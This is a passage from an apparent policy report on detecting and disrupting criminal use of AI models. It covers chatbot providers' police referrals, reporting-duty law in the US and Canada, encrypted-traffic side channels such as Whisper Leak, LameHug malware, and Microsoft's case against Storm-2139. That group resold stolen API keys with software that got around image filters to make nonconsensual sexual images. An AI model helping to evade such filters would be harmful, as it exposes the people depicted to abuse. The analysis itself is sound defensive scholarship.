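OpenAI has not published real figures to replace these invented ones. Rijo notes that the company's 30 October announcement omits which countries received the referrals, how many concerned a threat to a particular person, and how many led to arrests or charges. OpenAI says the referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and links to two news reports in support, one of which is about a cyberstalking case in Florida.

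The other comes from Brazil, where police arrested a 36-year-old farmer who had allegedly spent two months talking to ChatGPT about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's side of the conversation. The case shows that a referral can cross a border and lead to an arrest before anyone is hurt. It began too early to be one of the 200, since 54 days before 13 August is around 20 June, before the quarter started.

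*OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI will publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, but the company has not committed to particular figures. If it published the outcome of each referral, readers could estimate precision. To estimate recall, OpenAI could check how many known attackers had accounts and how many of those its systems had flagged before the attack. It has made at least one such check. *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (The Star, 2026) reports that an OpenAI investigator looked into whether the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel on New Year's Day 2025 had used ChatGPT. This method would probably understate recall, because it would leave out attacks that referrals prevented.

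### What governments ask for

Governments also request data from OpenAI, and they are doing so more often. For the second half of 2025, OpenAI published the number of requests it received and the number it answered with data, but for the first half of 2026 its *Trust & transparency* page lists only the number received.

| Type of request | Received, July–December 2025 | Led to disclosure | Received, January–June 2026 |
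|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content (name, email address, payment details) | 224 | 146 | 620 |
| Content (what the user typed or uploaded, and the replies) | 75 | 62 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 28 |

Requests for content roughly doubled, and the other two kinds rose almost threefold. These increases do not measure misuse. Detectives ask for a suspect's chat history for the same reason they ask for a search history, and a murder suspect may have used ChatGPT only to write job applications. Police may also be making more requests because they have learned that the records exist. The table does not show whether any request led to a charge, or whether police would have solved the cases without the data.

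The figures are even less informative about intelligence agencies. American rules let companies report national-security demands only in broad ranges, and OpenAI's range for the second half of 2025 was 0 to 249, so the true number could be zero.

### When a provider may tell the police

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act limits what a service provider can volunteer about the messages it holds for its users. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that the Act covers both what people type to a chatbot and what the chatbot replies. Courts have long treated the data that people send to a website as electronic communications, even though a computer is at the other end. At least one federal agent seems to agree, having cited the Act when applying for a warrant to OpenAI, although Pfefferkorn admits that the agent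 may have copied the wording from a template.

If this is right, police normally need a warrant to read someone's chats, and the provider is not allowed to hand them over unasked unless an exception applies. Under the Act's emergency exception, which matters most for violence, a provider may disclose messages to the authorities if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay, but it does not have to. OpenAI applies a similar standard to emergency requests from police, and it disclosed data in only one of the ten cases in late 2025.

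The emergency exception probably explains, in part, why OpenAI favors the word "imminent". A provider has a weaker legal justification for reporting someone who might turn violent next year. A government that wanted American companies to make such reports would probably need Congress to widen the exception, or would have to rely on users' consent in the terms of service.

Police can also start from a prompt and look for the person who typed it. In the warrant to OpenAI, a Homeland Security agent sought the account behind a particular exchange with ChatGPT. Pfefferkorn infers that OpenAI could also list every account that had entered a given prompt, which would let police search the whole user base for signs of a crime. She wants AI companies to refuse such requests when they are too broad. Google's experience shows how quickly such warrants can spread. Warrants for everyone who was near a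 crime scene grew to more than a quarter of those it received in the United States, until it changed how it stored location data and could no longer comply.

Lawmakers who want more referrals might order companies to scan every conversation for violent plans. In the United States, this would raise a problem under the Fourth Amendment. The amendment restricts searches by the government but not by private companies, so a company can read its own logs for its own reasons without a warrant. But LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, explains that courts can attribute a private search to the government if officials sufficiently encouraged or took part in it. A law requiring scans could therefore make each one a government search, conducted without a warrant or any suspicion of the user. A defendant could then ask the court to exclude the evidence, which might cause the prosecution to fail.

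Congress avoided this problem with child sexual abuse material. Section 2258A of the federal criminal code requires providers to report the material when they find it, but does not require them to look for it. In *United States v. Rosenow*, a federal appeals court held that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching", because companies remain free not to search. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. Software can often recognise a known illegal image by comparing it with a list, but nobody can compile a list of sentences that prove someone is about to attack a school.

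A company that must report only what it finds can reduce its obligations by looking less. If models refused nothing, the police would depend more on providers' monitoring, but American lawmakers would struggle to make that monitoring compulsory without risking that courts would exclude the evidence it produced.

### A duty to warn, in court and in Parliament

British Columbia sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco in September 2026, accusing it of negligence for failing to alert the police. Victims and their families had already sued there. OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia, where most of the witnesses and records are. In December, it argued that it had no legal duty to warn anyone. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI contrasted its position with that of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens "a readily identifiable person".

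The comparison goes back to *Tarasoff*, a California case about a student who told his therapist that he meant to kill a young woman and then did so in 1969. The state's supreme court held that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, argues that a similar duty for AI firms would clarify an uncertain area of law. VOX-Pol's *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?* points out that the student had named his victim, whereas people who write violently to a chatbot often name nobody, so courts would have to decide how specific a threat must be and whom the company should warn.

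Canadian politicians have talked about a reporting duty more than they have legislated for one. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, supported a single national threshold for reporting users who plot or threaten violence, according to the radio station CKOM. The federal government instead introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. According to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026), if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, a chatbot service would have to interrupt the conversation at once and direct the user to a crisis service with a human available. Companies would also have to be open about their thresholds for reporting such crises, according to the Government of Canada (2026).

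They would not have to report anyone, though. Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* interprets the bill as not requiring them to search proactively for harmful content either, which also makes it less likely to conflict with Canada's constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. The bill would create a Digital Safety Commission, which could issue guidance on when companies should contact the police, according to GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms*.

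If the bill had been in force in June 2025, OpenAI would have had to publish its referral threshold, and ChatGPT would have had to point the user to a crisis line if she had stated an intention to kill. OpenAI could still have decided not to call the RCMP. The requirement to interrupt the conversation applies to every user, so Canada's main legislative response to a reporting failure includes a model-level restriction.

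British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill in June but thought it fell short (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). In September she also asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney then promised that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but Karadeglija found it unclear whether he meant Bill C-34 or a new law (*Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

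By early December, a House of Commons committee had nearly finished hearing witnesses on the bill and expected to turn to amendments in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). The governing Liberals have a majority, so the minister can largely decide which changes pass. Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026) counts dozens of key issues that the government has left to later regulations, and DLA Piper expects the law to take years to come fully into force even after the bill passes.

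### Should companies report more people?

The best argument for a lower threshold is that police can do more with an early warning than with a late one. Supporters also distrust companies' incentives. Giansante (2026), in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*, compares AI providers with banks, which must report suspicious transactions, and health workers, who must report patients they believe pose a serious threat. An AI company sets its own threshold and faces no legal penalty for getting it wrong, so it has reason to stay silent. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy objects in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* that American companies made these decisions alone, with no Canadian regulator able to examine them. Canada's justice minister, Sean Fraser, said the government needed to learn which conversations police are "currently blind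 to" (620 CKRM).

Diab doubts that companies could apply a lower reporting threshold well. People ask chatbots for help with crime novels, act out scenes from games and vent about their bosses. Professionals who assess threats look at a person's psychiatric history, criminal record and access to weapons, and still find the task hard. An AI company usually has none of this information. Diab expects that a company with a legal duty to report would pass on ambiguous cases to protect itself, much as critics accuse banks of doing, and police would have to sort them out.

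The burden on police depends on how far the reporting threshold falls. If each referral takes ten hours of police work, 200 referrals a quarter would take 2,000 hours, which is trivial when spread over many countries. Referrals of the 12,000 harmless people in the example above would take 120,000 hours, or about 60 officers working for a year. If fear of penalties led companies to pass on every flag without reading it, the 1.2 million false alarms would take 12 million hours, or 6,000 officers working for a year. Police capacity is therefore a weak objection to OpenAI's present rule but a strong one to any law that punishes companies for missed reports and not for needless ones.

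These hours also leave out the harm to people who are wrongly reported, some of whom will be in a mental-health crisis when officers arrive unexpectedly at their door. Diab warns that people will stop confiding in chatbots if they believe anything they type could reach the police. He gives no figures, and OpenAI's referrals may still be too rare for users to notice. But those most likely to stop include people whom a chatbot might have directed to a doctor, and once they stop, the provider has no messages in which to detect a threat. JCCF (2026), a Canadian civil-liberties group, objects on principle that such proposals bring private conversations under state surveillance.

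One compromise is to send reports to an independent body staffed by threat-assessment professionals, which would decide what to pass to the police. Canada's financial intelligence centre already does this with banks' reports. Diab thinks such a body would still be judging fragments of conversation. It would, unless the government also let it see police and medical records. Those records would supply the missing context in a case like Tumbler Ridge, but another office would then be able to look into people's private lives.

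A provider can also restrict the model instead of reporting users, which protects their privacy but denies honest users some answers. OpenAI is doing some of both. Constantin reports that when OpenAI published its referral figure in October, it also announced that ChatGPT would give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, regardless of a user's "age or reason for asking". Historians and journalists will lose some useful answers as a result.

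SSRC's *Between 988 and 911* proposes that providers be required to publish a policy on violent users and follow it. They would refer threats that a human reviewer found credible, specific and imminent, and use discretion over material that was worrying but not clearly illegal. They would have no general duty to monitor. This would make it easier to hold a company to its own rules, but the threshold for referral would require a more specific threat than OpenAI's current one does. Based on what OpenAI has disclosed about June 2025, the Tumbler Ridge account would probably have fallen into the discretionary category, where OpenAI had already placed it.

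## Reading encrypted traffic: the Whisper Leak experiment

Referrals and bans depend on a provider that watches its users and decides to act. A state that could tell from network traffic what people ask chatbots would not need the provider's help. Chats are encrypted, but someone who runs a network or taps a cable can still see when each message passes, how large it is and where it is going. Traffic analysis draws conclusions from those facts without decrypting anything. In principle, it could cover every provider at once, including those in countries that ignore Western police.

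### Why encrypted replies leak information

An LLM writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most chatbots stream the answer, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready so that the user doesn't have to wait for the whole text. Each piece travels in its own encrypted message.

The standard encryption for web traffic hides a message's contents but usually adds a fixed number of bytes, so the message's size still reveals the length of the text. If encryption adds 100 bytes, the reply "Yes, money laundering is illegal" might leave the server as messages of 103, 101, 106, 111, 103 and 108 bytes. Many other sentences would produce the same six sizes, but a reply several hundred tokens long produces a fairly distinctive sequence.

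Timing also leaks information. Many services speed up their models by guessing several tokens ahead. This works best when the text is predictable, so predictable passages arrive in bursts and others more slowly.

### 28 models and one question

McDonald and Bar Or (2025), both at Microsoft, tested in *Whisper Leak* whether an observer could use these patterns to pick out chats on a chosen topic. They had an LLM write 100 phrasings of a question about the legality of money laundering, such as "Is it a no-no to launder money?", and sent each one 100 times to each of 28 models. They added random spaces so that providers would not reuse a stored answer. For comparison, they sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, once each. They recorded only the sizes of the encrypted messages and the time between them.

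The researchers then trained three kinds of classifier on the recordings. LightGBM builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. An LSTM is a neural network that reads a sequence in order and retains information about what came earlier. The third was a version of BERT, a small language model already trained on ordinary text, for which the researchers converted the sizes and gaps into a made-up vocabulary. They left 20 of the 100 phrasings out of the training data, so each classifier had to recognise wordings it had not been trained on.

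McDonald and Bar Or scored the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve. A classifier gives every chat a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more targets but also flags more innocent chats. The curve plots precision (the share of flagged chats that are targets) against recall (the share of targets that are flagged) at every threshold, and a perfect classifier has an area of 100%. The paper's text reports that 17 of the 28 models scored above 98%, but its results table shows 12 above 98% and 17 above 97%. Google's and Amazon's models leaked less, with scores between 71% and 84%. Packet sizes revealed far more than timing. For Mistral Large, the LSTM scored 100% from sizes alone and 64% from timing alone.

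Those scores come from a test in which nearly half the chats were about money laundering. Real traffic contains very few, so "Whisper Leak" also projected results for traffic with 10,000 ordinary chats for every target chat. For 17 models, the projection was 100% precision at 5% to 20% recall, meaning an observer would miss at least four in five target chats but raise no false alarms. Only eight models kept 100% precision at 50% recall.

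### A billion chats a day

Suppose people hold a billion chats a day, 1,000 of them are on the target topic, and the classifier has 10% recall. It would find 100 of those chats. The number of false alarms depends almost entirely on how often the classifier flags an ordinary chat. The last column below shows how many ordinary chats a test would need to run with no false alarms to show, with 95% confidence, that the true false-alarm rate is no higher than the one in the first column.

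| False-alarm rate | Right alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision | Ordinary chats needed in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 780 | 100 | about 1.28 million | 0.008% | about 2,340 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | about 100,000 | 0.1% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 100 | about 1,000 | 9% | about 3 million |

The Whisper Leak test could establish only the first of these rates. Its figures fit a test set of about 2,340 ordinary chats, a fifth of the 11,716. For several models, precision falls from 100% at 20% recall to 10.5% at 50% recall, which matches a single false alarm among 2,340 chats (0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 10,000 ÷ 2,340)). So "100% precision" means that no ordinary chat in a fairly small sample set off the classifier. If the true false-alarm rate were 1 in 780, a sample of that size would still produce no false alarms about one time in 20.

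McDonald and Bar Or warn that they are extrapolating from the test set and advise a conservative reading. For one model, they also collected a larger set of 121,111 recordings, roughly 109,000 of them ordinary chats. That would be enough to test a rate of 1 in 10,000, but they report only the area under the curve for this set. None of their datasets is large enough to test a rate of 1 in a million.

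The difference between the last two rows decides whether the method is usable. If each alarm took five minutes to check, 100,000 false alarms would need about a thousand full-time staff, and 1,000 would need about ten. Analysts also can't settle an alarm by examining the encrypted traffic further, so the agency would have to ask the provider for the text, far more often than governments do now.

An agency could reduce false alarms by waiting until the same person sets off the classifier twice. If 1.2 billion honest users each held 25 chats a month and the false-alarm rate were 1 in 10,000, about three million users would set it off at least once in a month by chance, but only about 3,600 would do so twice. Someone who held ten chats on the target topic would have a 26% chance of setting it off twice. McDonald and Bar Or expect that monitoring a user over several conversations would help,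 though they did not test it. The calculation assumes that false alarms are random, but they probably aren't, because someone whose job or hobby produces replies that resemble the target will set off the classifier repeatedly.

The classifier's flags are much more reliable when police already have a suspect. If 100 of a suspect's 1,000 chats are on the topic, the classifier finds ten of them and raises about one false alarm, even at the worst rate in the table. But if the provider is in a country that cooperates, police can get a warrant and read the chats. Traffic analysis would therefore help most when a known suspect's provider won't comply.

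### What the 2026 benchmark adds

Whisper Leak had one target topic. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) examined what else the same kind of data reveals. The researchers ran ten open-weight models on their own server and sent each model 60 prompts, 100 times each, for a total of 60,000 interactions.

Their classifier was 97.7% accurate at identifying which of the ten models had produced a reply. It could distinguish two models built on the same base, because further training had changed how one of them answers. An agency could therefore often work out which model a suspect uses. Accuracy fell from 93.2% to 69.5% when the researchers had the prompts reworded, so a classifier trained on one style of use works less well on another.

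Identifying a prompt's purpose is harder. The six categories were summarising, writing code, mathematics, logic puzzles, technical explanation and adversarial requests. From the replies alone, the classifier chose the right category 67% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing, though the paper's summary gives 76.7%. The classifier most often confused code with mathematics, since both produce long answers in steps.

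Adversarial requests are the category closest to misuse. For what appears to be that category, the classifier caught 71% of cases, and 66% of its alarms were right. The second figure is that high partly because one prompt in six belonged to the category. The figures imply that the classifier also flagged about 7% of all other chats. In the example of a billion chats, it would find about 710 of the 1,000 targets and raise some 72 million false alarms a day.

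The benchmark also includes 2,838 runs in which teams of two to five AI agents worked together on one of ten kinds of task, such as fixing bugs, analysing contracts or bargaining. Agents exchange far more messages with a model than a person does, which gives an observer more traffic to analyse. The classifier identified the kind of task about 85% of the time. From one agent's traffic alone, it was right 67% of the time when the agents talked to each other directly and 78% when a central planner coordinated them. A classifier trained on one of these arrangements and tested on the other was right only 52% of the time.

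This matters for attacks like GTG-1002's, in which agents did most of the work. An observer on the right network could have seen thousands of requests streaming to a model provider and might have guessed that agents were writing or testing code, but a software company's traffic looks much the same. None of the ten tasks was an attack, so the benchmark does not show whether a criminal's agents produce different traffic from a penetration tester's.

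Pouryousef and colleagues also used only recordings that belonged to one of the categories on the list, and they gave the classifier the start and end points of each interaction. An agency would have neither advantage, because real people ask about topics outside the list, often in several windows at once.

### How far providers have closed the leak

McDonald and Bar Or began warning providers in June 2025 and delayed publication until November. By then OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft had deployed defences. Other providers declined to do so, and some never answered. The results above for the 28 models predate these fixes.

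OpenAI and Microsoft add random filler to each piece of a reply, so that its size no longer matches the length of the text. On Microsoft's GPT-4o mini, this lowered the attack's best score from 97.5% to 92.9%. This small drop matters because scores at that level can mean low precision when targets are rare. In the main experiment, a model that scored 93.4% had a projected precision of only 2.3% at 10% recall. McDonald and Bar Or think the filler probably makes the attack impractical for now. Sending tokens in groups of five or more removed most of the risk for most of the models they tried. Mixing in fake messages helped less and doubled or tripled the traffic.

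The defences often cover only the provider's own website. *NETECHO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined seven common ways of delivering a model's replies and found full protection in only one, the chatbots that companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic run themselves. A hospital or law firm that builds its own chatbot on the same models may receive well-protected text from the provider and then stream it to users one token at a time. In the six weaker set-ups, a classifier choosing from ten medical or legal topics was right between 73% and 98% of the time. The researchers could also reconstruct much of the wording of many conversations. They had first sent thousands of their own questions to each application, and they knew that every conversation would be medical or legal, so the experiment is closer to spying on one clinic's patients than to searching a country's traffic.

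Sending data at a constant rate would hide nearly everything, but *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (2026), which covers web browsing, reports that one such scheme more than doubles bandwidth use. It also reports that when researchers retested nine lower-overhead defences with newer classifiers, most protected less well than their designers had claimed. Some leakage will therefore probably last for years, though it will vary between services. Careful criminals can choose a well-protected service, but a small clinic's patients can't control how its chatbot sends their answers.

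### A topic is not an intent

Even with a perfect classifier, an agency would have learned only that somebody asked about money laundering. All 100 target questions are about the law. Bank employees, law students, journalists and novelists ask such questions, and a professional launderer may never need to. If one in a hundred people who ask is laundering money, the 100 correct alarms a day in the example include one launderer. Waiting for a second alarm on the same person would lower that share, because people such as bank compliance trainers ask about money laundering every week.

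A provider can detect more because it can read the conversation, which is how Anthropic detected the misuse behind the Moscow procurement manager's routine-looking purchases. When encrypted, a price enquiry on behalf of a sanctioned weapons maker could look nearly the same as one on behalf of a bakery.

The comparison chats in Whisper Leak were also very different from the target topic. A question about money laundering is easier to distinguish from one about rainbows than from one about tax evasion, and the experiment did not test closely related topics separately.

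Often the observer can't tell whose chat it is either. An office usually sends all its traffic through one or a few internet addresses, so hundreds of employees look like one customer from outside. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes further obstacles. A provider may sit behind a delivery network that also serves unrelated websites. An aggregator resells hundreds of models through a single address, and a relay can pass requests on under a name unrelated to AI. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer sends no traffic to a model provider at all.

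### LameHug, malware that calls a model

Destination data is often more useful for the narrower job of finding infected computers. In July 2025 CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency response team, reported malware called LameHug, which it linked with moderate confidence to the Russian military hackers known as APT28. The malware arrived by email at Ukrainian government bodies. Once running, it contacted Hugging Face, a public platform that hosts AI models, and had an open-weight model turn written instructions into Windows commands. It then ran those commands to gather information about the computer and copy documents.

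A refusal would probably not have prevented this, because system administrators ask for the same commands every day. But an official's computer has little reason to contact a model-hosting service by itself, and the ministry's security staff can see the contact without knowing what the computer sent. Suppose a ministry with 5,000 computers bans outside AI services. In one month 20 computers contact one anyway, two because of malware and 18 because employees broke the rule. Only 10% of the flagged computers have malware, but checking all 20 takes a day or two, and the ministry owns them.

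Watching for connections to outside models also holds up better than searching for known malicious files. Attackers like GTG-20006 can keep rebuilding their malware, but any version that depends on an outside model must still contact one. Once CERT-UA has published a destination, other organizations can also search their old connection records for it.

The method works less well where employees use AI freely. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 survey in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's rules, so an unexpected connection to an AI service will usually come from an employee using a chatbot. Canale and Soulis built a detector that runs on the computer itself, where it can check which program opened a connection and whether that program also runs commands. In a small test with 12 artificial agents on one computer, it found every agent in most runs. It raised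 no alarm on programs that behaved the same way but contacted a service unrelated to AI, while two simpler rules based only on behaviour flagged all of those harmless programs.

The detector's main weakness was timing. When a provider shared a delivery network with other services, the detector could identify the provider for only one to five minutes after the connection, and a single scan caught an intermittently running agent about a third of the time. Malware that sends a model one query and then stops communicating could easily escape an hourly scan. An organization can also block model services on computers that don't need them, which stops malware like LameHug from reaching its model and leaves the model unchanged for everyone else.

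### Who may collect the traffic

The ministry in this example needs no special powers to monitor its own computers, but monitoring everyone else's traffic requires legal authority. American and British law differ on how broadly an agency may monitor that traffic.

Section 702, the American law that lapsed in June, still supports surveillance because orders already issued stay in force until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal*. A special court approved a year of collection in March 2026, and Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, puts the end date at 17 March 2027. *The FISA Section 702 Debate* (2026), by the American privacy group EPIC, lists as a myth the idea that surveillance would "go dark" after the lapse. The administration asked Congress in November to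 restore the law. As of 18 November, Congress had not settled whether to do so through the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

Section 702 is poorly suited to scanning everyone's chats. Agencies must choose foreign targets abroad and collect on identifiers such as their email addresses and phone numbers. There were an estimated 349,823 such targets in 2025, far fewer than a whole population. Traffic analysis would also be mostly unnecessary for those targets. If Pfefferkorn is right that American communications law covers chatbots, AI companies probably count as providers under Section 702 too, because it uses the same definitions. An agency could then demand the text of a target's chats.

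The technique would be more useful against services outside American reach, such as Chinese ones. American agencies collect much of their foreign intelligence abroad under Executive Order 12333, which doesn't expire and doesn't rely on compelling American companies.

British law comes closer to allowing a broad scan. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the heads of the intelligence services can apply for a warrant to intercept communications in bulk. A minister issues the warrant and a senior judge must approve it. Its main purpose must be to obtain the communications of people overseas, or data about those communications. The Act has no expiry date, and Parliament amended it in 2024 without removing these powers. Analysts generally need a further warrant to pick out and read the messages of someone known to be in Britain. They do not need one for data about the messages, which would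 probably include the sizes and times of encrypted messages. If so, they would not need the further warrant to run a classifier that infers from this data what the person asked.

The monitoring would mostly affect people whom nobody suspects. To find 100 target chats, the system in the example has to examine a billion, and at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 it wrongly flags about 36 million chats a year. Section 702 surveillance already collects messages from people who are not targets but write to one. The FBI searched that data for Americans' communications 7,413 times in 2025, down from 119,383 in 2022. Democratic senator Ron Wyden and civil-liberties groups want agencies to get a warrant before such searches. The groups' proposed reform would protect only Americans, so it would not help chatbot users in other countries.

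A classifier trained to find money laundering can be retrained to find other topics. McDonald and Bar Or worry most about governments looking for political dissent and about the exposure of people with health or legal problems. To keep using traffic analysis against criminals, an agency would need providers to leave the leak unfixed, which would also let any other government, or anyone sharing the user's WiFi, exploit it.

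## Cutting off access: Storm-2139 and resold accounts

Once a provider or agency finds a criminal using a model, the most direct way to stop them is access revocation, which means using a ban, a cancelled key, a court order or sanctions to end a user's or group's access to the model. Microsoft combined several of these measures against Storm-2139, its name for a group that used keys stolen from Microsoft's customers to sell access to AI services.

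### The business Microsoft sued

Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service lets companies use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. Each customer has an API key, a random string of 52 characters, and Microsoft treats anyone who presents the key as that customer. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the company discovered in late July 2024 that someone was using customers' keys to make images its rules forbid. The keys belonged to several companies, including some in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft doesn't know how the group responsible got all of them, but programmers sometimes accidentally leave keys in code they publish, and Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes the group as collecting exposed credentials from public sources.

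The group's creators wrote the software, and its providers adapted and sold it, often at several price levels. When a customer requested an image, a relay server passed the request to Microsoft with a stolen key. The software also got around some of Microsoft's filters. Customers made thousands of prohibited images, many of them sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. Some members ran similar relays for Google's and other companies' AI services.

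Microsoft accused seven people of being end users. Three of them apparently never made anything that broke Microsoft's content rules. A classifier that looks for harmful images would have missed those three, but someone watching for unusual use of a key could have caught all seven.

The filters were probably part of the reason this business existed. If the image model had refused nothing, people who wanted such images could have made them from ordinary accounts, and Microsoft would have had the users' sign-up and payment details instead of those of a company in Pennsylvania. The users would have been easier to identify, but more people would probably have made the images, and closing their accounts would not have removed pictures already online.

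### Cancelled keys, a seized website and four names

Microsoft first revoked the group's access, which it could do without anyone's permission. Masada, a lawyer in the company's Digital Crimes Unit, which investigates criminals who abuse its products, wrote in January 2025 in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that Microsoft did this when it discovered the activity. The customer who owns a key can also replace it. Cancelling a key stops every request that uses it, but the thief keeps the software and any other keys. Cancelling it also interrupts the owner's programs until someone installs a new key.

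Microsoft also strengthened its filters, a model-level restriction, against the activity it had seen. Because it did both, nobody can tell from this case how well revoking access would have worked alone.

On 19 December 2024, nearly five months after the discovery, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, accusing them of breaking laws on computer intrusion, copyright, trademarks and racketeering. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) lists Michael Nachmanoff as the judge. The court issued two pretrial orders, a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on. The court papers became public only in January, so the group had little chance to move the site first.

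Microsoft decided when to use the state's power to seize the website, and against whom. It has a long history of doing this. Lawfare's *Cybercrime Disruption through Civil Litigation and Equitable Remedies* explains that the company often already knows which domain names and internet addresses criminals use to control their malware, because the malware attacks Microsoft's products and customers. Microsoft can therefore take a list of these names and addresses to a judge without a police force or intelligence agency having to find the servers.

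A Virginia court could act against people abroad because their web addresses ended in ".org" and ".net", and the organizations that run the central directories for both endings are in Reston, Virginia. Visitors need those directories to reach a site by its name, so an American judge can order a change to the directory even if the site's owner lives in Iran. The same order would probably achieve little against an address with a Russian ending.

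Masada wrote that seizing the site would also help Microsoft identify the people involved, learn how they made money, and find more of their infrastructure. The relay kept records of users' requests and saved copies of the images on a rented Amazon machine, also in Virginia. Those copies carried a hidden label showing that Azure OpenAI had generated the images.

In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. It had learned more after the seizure, partly because members of the group began to blame one another. Some apparently emailed accusations to Microsoft's lawyers, and one sender claimed that a single relay had more than 3,500 users. Others published the lawyers' names, photographs and personal information.

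Microsoft takes this reaction, a quarrel on a message board, as evidence of a powerful deterrent. The quarrel shows that the members were frightened, but counts of the stolen keys in use before and after the lawsuit would be much better evidence of deterrence, and Microsoft has not published them.

### No reported arrest

When it named the defendants, Microsoft said it was preparing criminal referrals to police in the United States and abroad. It withheld the names of two more suspects, in Illinois and Florida, to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It also dropped its civil claims against the Illinois suspect in case prosecutors brought charges.

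Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the Digital Crimes Unit's major cases that runs to June 2026, mentions no arrest or conviction for Storm-2139. The same list does mention them for two groups that sold kits for stealing passwords:

| Group | Microsoft's seizure | Reported result for the people involved |
|---|---|---|
| Fake ONNX | 240 domains, November 2024 | An Egyptian court sentenced members to two to three years in prison in February 2026 |
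| Storm-2139 | The website, after the December 2024 suit | None |
| RaccoonO365 | 338 domains, September 2025 | Arrests in Nigeria in December 2025 |

Civil seizures can therefore lead to arrests, including in countries where Western police might expect difficulty. Three of the Storm-2139 suspects live in Britain or the United States, where police could reach them fairly easily. Prosecutors may be working in secret, or they may not consider the case a priority. It may seem less urgent than password theft, which leads to emptied bank accounts, because the direct financial losses fell on Microsoft and a few of its customers.

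Microsoft says it cut off the group's revenue. It is harder to know whether the sellers set up again elsewhere, as criminals often do after a seizure. Other people already had copies of the software, which worked with keys from several AI companies.

### Stolen keys and honest owners

Cancelling a stolen key cuts off the thief, but the account is in somebody else's name, so neither the key's owner nor the provider can find the thief by searching for a known criminal. This makes stolen keys attractive to criminals who are much more dangerous than Storm-2139's customers. Cancelling a key is easy, but somebody has to notice the misuse first. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates who ran extortion attacks with a stolen Claude key kept using it for about three weeks.

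On Azure, as at OpenAI, software flags suspicious activity and authorized employees may read it. If they confirm abuse, Microsoft emails the customer. If the abuser used a stolen key, the email goes to the key's owner, who can check whether its own staff made the requests and replace the key.

Microsoft stores prompts and answers for up to 30 days for this purpose, but customers with sensitive data can get approval to turn the monitoring off. Microsoft then stores none of their prompts or answers, so if someone steals one of these customers' keys, investigators have no conversations to read. The customer's bill and the connection records may be the only warning.

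Owners can limit the damage from stolen keys, even without detecting the theft, by replacing their keys on a schedule. If a company replaces its key every seven days, a thief who steals it at a random moment can use it for three and a half days on average, and never for more than seven. Microsoft advises regular replacement, and for important systems it recommends a sign-in service that doesn't use fixed keys. However, keys remain the default for most Azure services, and a busy company will often accept it.

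A provider can also search public code for its own customers' keys and cancel any it finds. The French-speaking extortionist ran a similar search, looking through 1.8 million Android apps for credentials to exploit. If the provider finds a key first, it protects that customer without reading any conversations.

The UK's NCSC reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, as attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access. A reseller may use stolen keys, or may open accounts in bulk and pass many people's requests through them. Either way, the provider sees the reseller's account, not the person behind each request. Closing the account cuts off every buyer at once, including people who bought access only because the provider doesn't serve their country. The buyers can then go to another reseller, and the provider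 loses its best lead for identifying them.

### Twenty-four thousand accounts

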